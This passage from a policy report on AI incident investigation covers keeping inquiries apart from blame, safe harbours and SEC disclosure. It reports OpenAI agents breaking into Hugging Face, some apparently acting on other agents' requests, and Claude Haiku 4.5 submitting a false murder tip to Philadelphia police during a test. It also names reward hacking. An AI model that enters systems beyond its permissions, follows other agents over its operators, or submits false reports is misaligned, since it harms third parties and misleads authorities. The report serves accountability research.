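The definition is also hard to apply to many agents acting together. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were responding to requests and assignments from other agents. Wijk and colleagues say the agents may have taken these for instructions, and report that one researcher told them OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. Another agent is not the operator, and calling it an adversary seems wrong when both are running the same test for the same company. It is sensible to treat the group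 as the source, which the definition allows because it refers to "one or more" agents. Otherwise, each agent could count as instructed by the next, and the breach would have no source.

Several of the ten practices address problems that arose in the August inquiries. These include limiting agents' communication to intended channels, setting criteria for near misses and their severity, and building ways to stop a run quickly. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them, which would make reruns possible. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. The guidance does not supply categories of cause, so a developer could use those of Ezell and colleagues.

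Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance is voluntary and written mainly for the company that runs the agents, though its ten practices include coordinating with affected parties and having developers set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. In the days before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face could not have used the guidance to find out whose agents were in its systems.

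NIST may carry the distinction into its main guide to incident response. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST slides list reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, as a malfunction alongside invented facts and excessive flattery. Under that scheme, investigators of a breach like the one at Hugging Face would need the first part to examine the systems the agents entered and the second to examine why the agents tried to enter them.

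## Should investigation be kept apart from blame?

OpenAI published its own account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued the company over the breach. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to write a shorter report. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need those facts to prevent similar incidents, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use them to establish what the company knew and when.

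People who want to keep investigation apart from blame argue that witnesses speak freely only when nobody can use their words against them. In the invented collision between a delivery robot and a cyclist, the remote employee knows whether she could watch six screens at once and whether she had complained about it. If she could lose her job or face a criminal charge because of her answer, she would be wise to say little, and investigators would lose their best evidence about the staffing. But the cyclist needs the same answer to prove negligence. If the law keeps it confidential, the grocery chain learns from the collision, but the cyclist may go without compensation.

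People disagree partly because they treat protection as one thing. The law can protect a witness's statement to investigators, the investigators' conclusions, or the company itself, by waiving penalties or damages. Protecting the employee's statement might be enough to make her talk, and the cyclist could still sue using the staffing records, but waiving damages would end the cyclist's claim.

### The American rule on NTSB reports

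US law bars NTSB reports from civil suits for damages. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the report that contains the board's analysis and probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports.

If Herzberg's family had gone to trial over the Tempe crash, their lawyers could not have shown the jury the NTSB's finding that Uber had a poor safety culture. They could probably have used the investigators' timeline of how the software labelled her, and hired an expert to explain the software's faults. The rule therefore denies families an authoritative opinion but leaves them most of the facts, and it does the most harm to families who cannot afford an expert.

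The ban does not mention criminal trials or make witnesses' statements secret. For example, the NTSB published what Vasquez told it about her phones. So a witness who may face a charge still has good reason to be guarded. The NTSB also investigates only transport accidents, so the ban does not cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into a company's systems.

### Britain's incident inspectors

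Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents, who must be a civil servant. The inspectors' main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from automated vehicles. The Act states, "It is no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability".

Inspectors may investigate any incident on a British road that arises from the presence of an authorised automated vehicle and causes damage or could have done so, unless ministers exclude that kind of incident. This covers near misses, which the US order on crash reports leaves out. Inspectors may also look into events off the road that could lead to an incident on it, such as a fault that appears in a depot. They have considerable powers:

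- They can require anyone to hand over information or to leave evidence undisturbed.
- With a magistrate's warrant, or without one if waiting would undermine the investigation, they can search premises and operate the computers there. They can take an item away only if recording it would not be enough.
- They can require the police to share evidence and to let them interview a witness first, even if the witness is a criminal suspect.

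Anyone who obstructs an inspector or refuses a demand without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. So does anyone who gives a misleading answer, either knowingly or without caring whether it is misleading. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A written answer that failed to mention that a pedestrian had been dragged, as Cruise's reports to NHTSA did, might well count as misleading.

The Act therefore compels people to answer and then limits disclosure of what they say. An inspector who discloses information without legal authority also commits an offence, unless the person who provided it consented or another defence applies. But ministers can make regulations that allow disclosure for particular purposes, and can decide whether courts may admit the information or the inspectors' reports. The reports may include findings from which a reader could infer blame, but may not give an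 opinion on it.

These regulations will largely determine how separate the inspectors' work is from the courts'. A person injured by an automated car would benefit greatly from showing a court a report that traced her injury to a late detection. But if an inspector compelled a suspect to talk and her answers reached the prosecutor, she would be at a serious disadvantage, and inspectors could no longer expect the next suspect to be candid.

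The inspectors do not appear to have started work. An undated copy of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 on the official legislation website marks the section on their purpose as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, has a section on incident investigation. The call was still open in January 2026, according to Gardner (2026) in *Beyond the green light*, written for the law firm Shoosmiths. PACTS, a British transport safety charity, describes the detailed regulations as anticipated. The inspectors may therefore not start until the rest of the scheme does, which is due in the second half of 2027.

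### GovAI's proposals and safe harbours

No inspector of this kind exists for AI agents. In its September 2026 brief, GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that the firms' agents had breached. Some incidents led to investigations, but these were voluntary and limited. EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

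GovAI recommends independent investigations for serious cases. It also wants developers to plan how to fix the failures, regulators to check that they have done so, and other developers to be told what went wrong. Finally, it wants more reliable *attribution*, meaning ways to tell whose agent did something, which Hugging Face lacked in July.

Investigators would also depend on the data that GovAI wants developers to preserve. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the technical records would include users' interactions with the system, the actions of agents, and changes to their tasks or permissions. The organisational records would include design changes after release, documented safeguards, and the routes by which staff approve decisions or raise concerns. Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, because the logs contain users' private data, and researchers have shown that people can sometimes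 be re-identified from data meant to be anonymous.

Preserved records also make it easier to protect witnesses. If the log and the staffing history survive, an injured person can build her case from them without needing a confession from an employee. Without those records, a confidential interview might be the only evidence of what happened.

GovAI's most disputable recommendation is to pilot *safe harbours* to encourage candid, early reporting. A safe harbour is a promise that a company will escape some legal consequence if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. Which consequence the company escapes matters a great deal.

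Suppose the robot's builder discovers that its software caused an injury, and nobody else has made the connection. If the builder reports it, it will pay $10 million, half in damages to the victim and half as a penalty to the regulator. If it stays silent, there is a one-in-five chance that someone will find out, so it will pay 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million on average.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Builder's cheaper choice | What the victim receives |
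|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $10 million | $2 million | Silence | $5 million, one time in five |
| Penalty waived for reporting | $5 million | $2 million | Silence | $5 million, one time in five |
| Penalty and damages waived for reporting | Nothing | $2 million | Report | Nothing |
| Penalty waived for reporting, raised to $25 million for concealment | $5 million | $6 million | Report | $5 million |

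In this example, waiving the penalty is not enough to get the incident reported. Waiving the damages would get it reported, but at the victim's expense. A penalty for concealment would do so and leave her claim intact, provided the penalty is large and the chance of discovery is high enough. Better attribution and preserved data would increase that chance. Cruise's official penalties for withholding facts came to just over $2.1 million.

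There are other objections to safe harbours. A company could file an early, vague report to secure protection before it knew how serious the incident was. If the protection covered every document attached to a report, the company's lawyers could attach the most embarrassing ones to keep them out of court. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting the report but not the records it is based on. An agency that depends on voluntary reports might also become reluctant to punish the companies that send them, which would be harder to prevent.

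The best reply to these objections is that victims cannot sue over incidents they never hear about. A safe harbour that revealed more incidents might therefore leave victims better off overall, as long as they could still claim damages. GovAI recommends a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows how large the effect would be.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named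 on the page. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator received it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The interval was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. Fear of blame cannot explain those 72 days, and a safe harbour could have shortened only the last nine.

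The delay did little harm because a spam filter happened to catch the tip. For 81 days the police had no way of knowing that a machine had written it. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent that time looking for a witness who did not exist, or suspecting a resident who fitted the description. The delay also affected anyone else whose website the model might visit. Anthropic ended the automated test only when it discovered the tip, and then added another check for future tests. It could have taken both steps in July if it had been watching what its model submitted.

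Anthropic published a report on 9 October on this and other incidents, which it said had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the outside organisations, because some had asked it not to, as Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Confidentiality can therefore protect the affected party as well as the company, although the Philadelphia police chose to publicise their own case.

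On the same day, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. This requirement is compatible with both sides of the dispute, since a company can tell those affected what its model did before anyone decides who was at fault. Hoefer reports that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force has since asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report incidents to the government.

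Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence that companies will report incidents without a promise of protection. But Anthropic risked little by disclosing this one, since the tip had harmed nobody and the police system had discarded it. Other companies have had more damaging incidents to report.

### What listed companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue them over misleading ones. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often AI incidents appear in these filings. They fixed their main methods in advance and started with the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed American companies.

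For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special-event reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Reported a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Described the same type of technology or harm as a general risk | 278 | 90.6% |
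| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven of the 307 incidents (2.3 per cent) had a disclosure that an investor could trace to the event or its legal consequences. The general warnings were often only loosely relevant. Of the 278 general warnings, 84 covered both the technology and the harm involved in the incident.

The seven cases mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that had used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise. Two other cases concerned Meta and one concerned Tesla. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content had a disclosure of this kind.

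The study does not show that fear of blame kept the other 300 incidents out. Companies have to tell investors what is *material*, meaning likely to matter to a reasonable investor, and most of these incidents may not have been. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that they make no finding of unlawful silence. The press had also reported the incidents, and companies may have discussed them in press releases or calls with investors, which the study did not search. The pattern suggests that legal action can bring facts into the open, but seven cases are too few to test the idea, and one of the study's categories consists of legal consequences by definition.

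The count of seven is also slightly uncertain. A second coder independently classified 68 of the incidents and disagreed with all three of the "legal consequence" labels, and Chincholikar and Chawla put the true figure for their sample between five and seven. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no missed disclosures, but that is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7 per cent, which would mean some 20 more disclosures among the 300.

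Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, but 92.5 per cent of incidents still have no traceable disclosure when the five companies with the most incidents are excluded. A bigger limitation is that the study left out 243 incidents involving private companies, a category that included OpenAI and Anthropic.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and major outages. They base the proposal on the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents. The proposal would probably increase disclosures, but it would serve investors better than victims, because one cyclist's broken wrist would rarely affect a large company's share price.

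### Designs that combine candour with accountability

Investigators can take a middle course between full secrecy and full exposure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries and considers, among other choices, whether a regulator or a non-regulatory agency should run the system. The table shows how four designs would apply to the collision between the robot and the cyclist.

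| Design | What would happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports with published summaries | The employee describes her workload to an agency that cannot punish anyone, and it publishes an account without names | The cyclist may not learn that the account concerns her case |
| Two parallel inquiries | Safety investigators interview the employee, while the police or a regulator collect their own evidence | It costs more, and what she says in one interview may influence the other |
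| Open facts and protected analysis | Both sides receive the log and staffing records, but the investigators' conclusions stay out of court | The cyclist has to pay for her own expert |
| Conditional safe harbour | The chain avoids a penalty if it reports promptly, tells the cyclist and preserves the log, but still owes her damages | It has little effect on a company that does not expect to be caught |

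American aviation has long used confidential reports to keep investigation apart from blame. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, may not use the reports to punish pilots, except in the case of accidents and crimes.

That exception suggests treating near misses differently from AI incidents that hurt somebody. Strong confidentiality does little harm after a near miss, because there is no injured victim, and it could yield evidence that nobody now collects. Once somebody has been hurt, she should have access to the facts, and only witnesses' statements and investigators' opinions need protection. Removing names would work less well in AI than in aviation, because so few companies train the most capable models that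 readers could often guess which one a summary described.

Parallel inquiries already happen. At Tempe, the police and the NTSB both investigated. Three inquiries examined the Hugging Face breach, but none had legal powers to demand evidence. The British inspectors will have those powers, and their right to interview a suspect before the police do will be a hard test of whether two inquiries can stay separate.

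Regulators could not tell which design works simply by counting reports, because an increase might mean that people are more candid or that more incidents are happening. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields in which confidential or non-punitive channels significantly affected how many incidents people recorded. That effect alone does not establish whether those fields became safer.

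A better measure would compare companies' reports with a list compiled by outsiders, such as victims, journalists and security researchers. Suppose outsiders find 40 incidents in a year, and companies had reported 20 of them. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample, companies report about half of all incidents. If companies filed 60 reports that year, there were probably about 60 / 0.5 = 120 incidents. Regulators could repeat the calculation after introducing a safe harbour to see whether the share reported had risen. The method would probably overstate that share, since conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. This matters less for a comparison over time, as long as the bias stays about the same.

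Regulators would also need to check whether the reports were candid and whether victims were worse off. Independent investigators could record which important facts a company had left out of its first account. Courts and insurers could supply figures on how many injured people received compensation and how long it took. A safe harbour that raised the share of incidents reported from 50 to 80 per cent would look much less attractive if payments to victims fell by half. Even a good pilot might be inconclusive, because there are so few leading developers that one company's change of policy could explain the whole difference.
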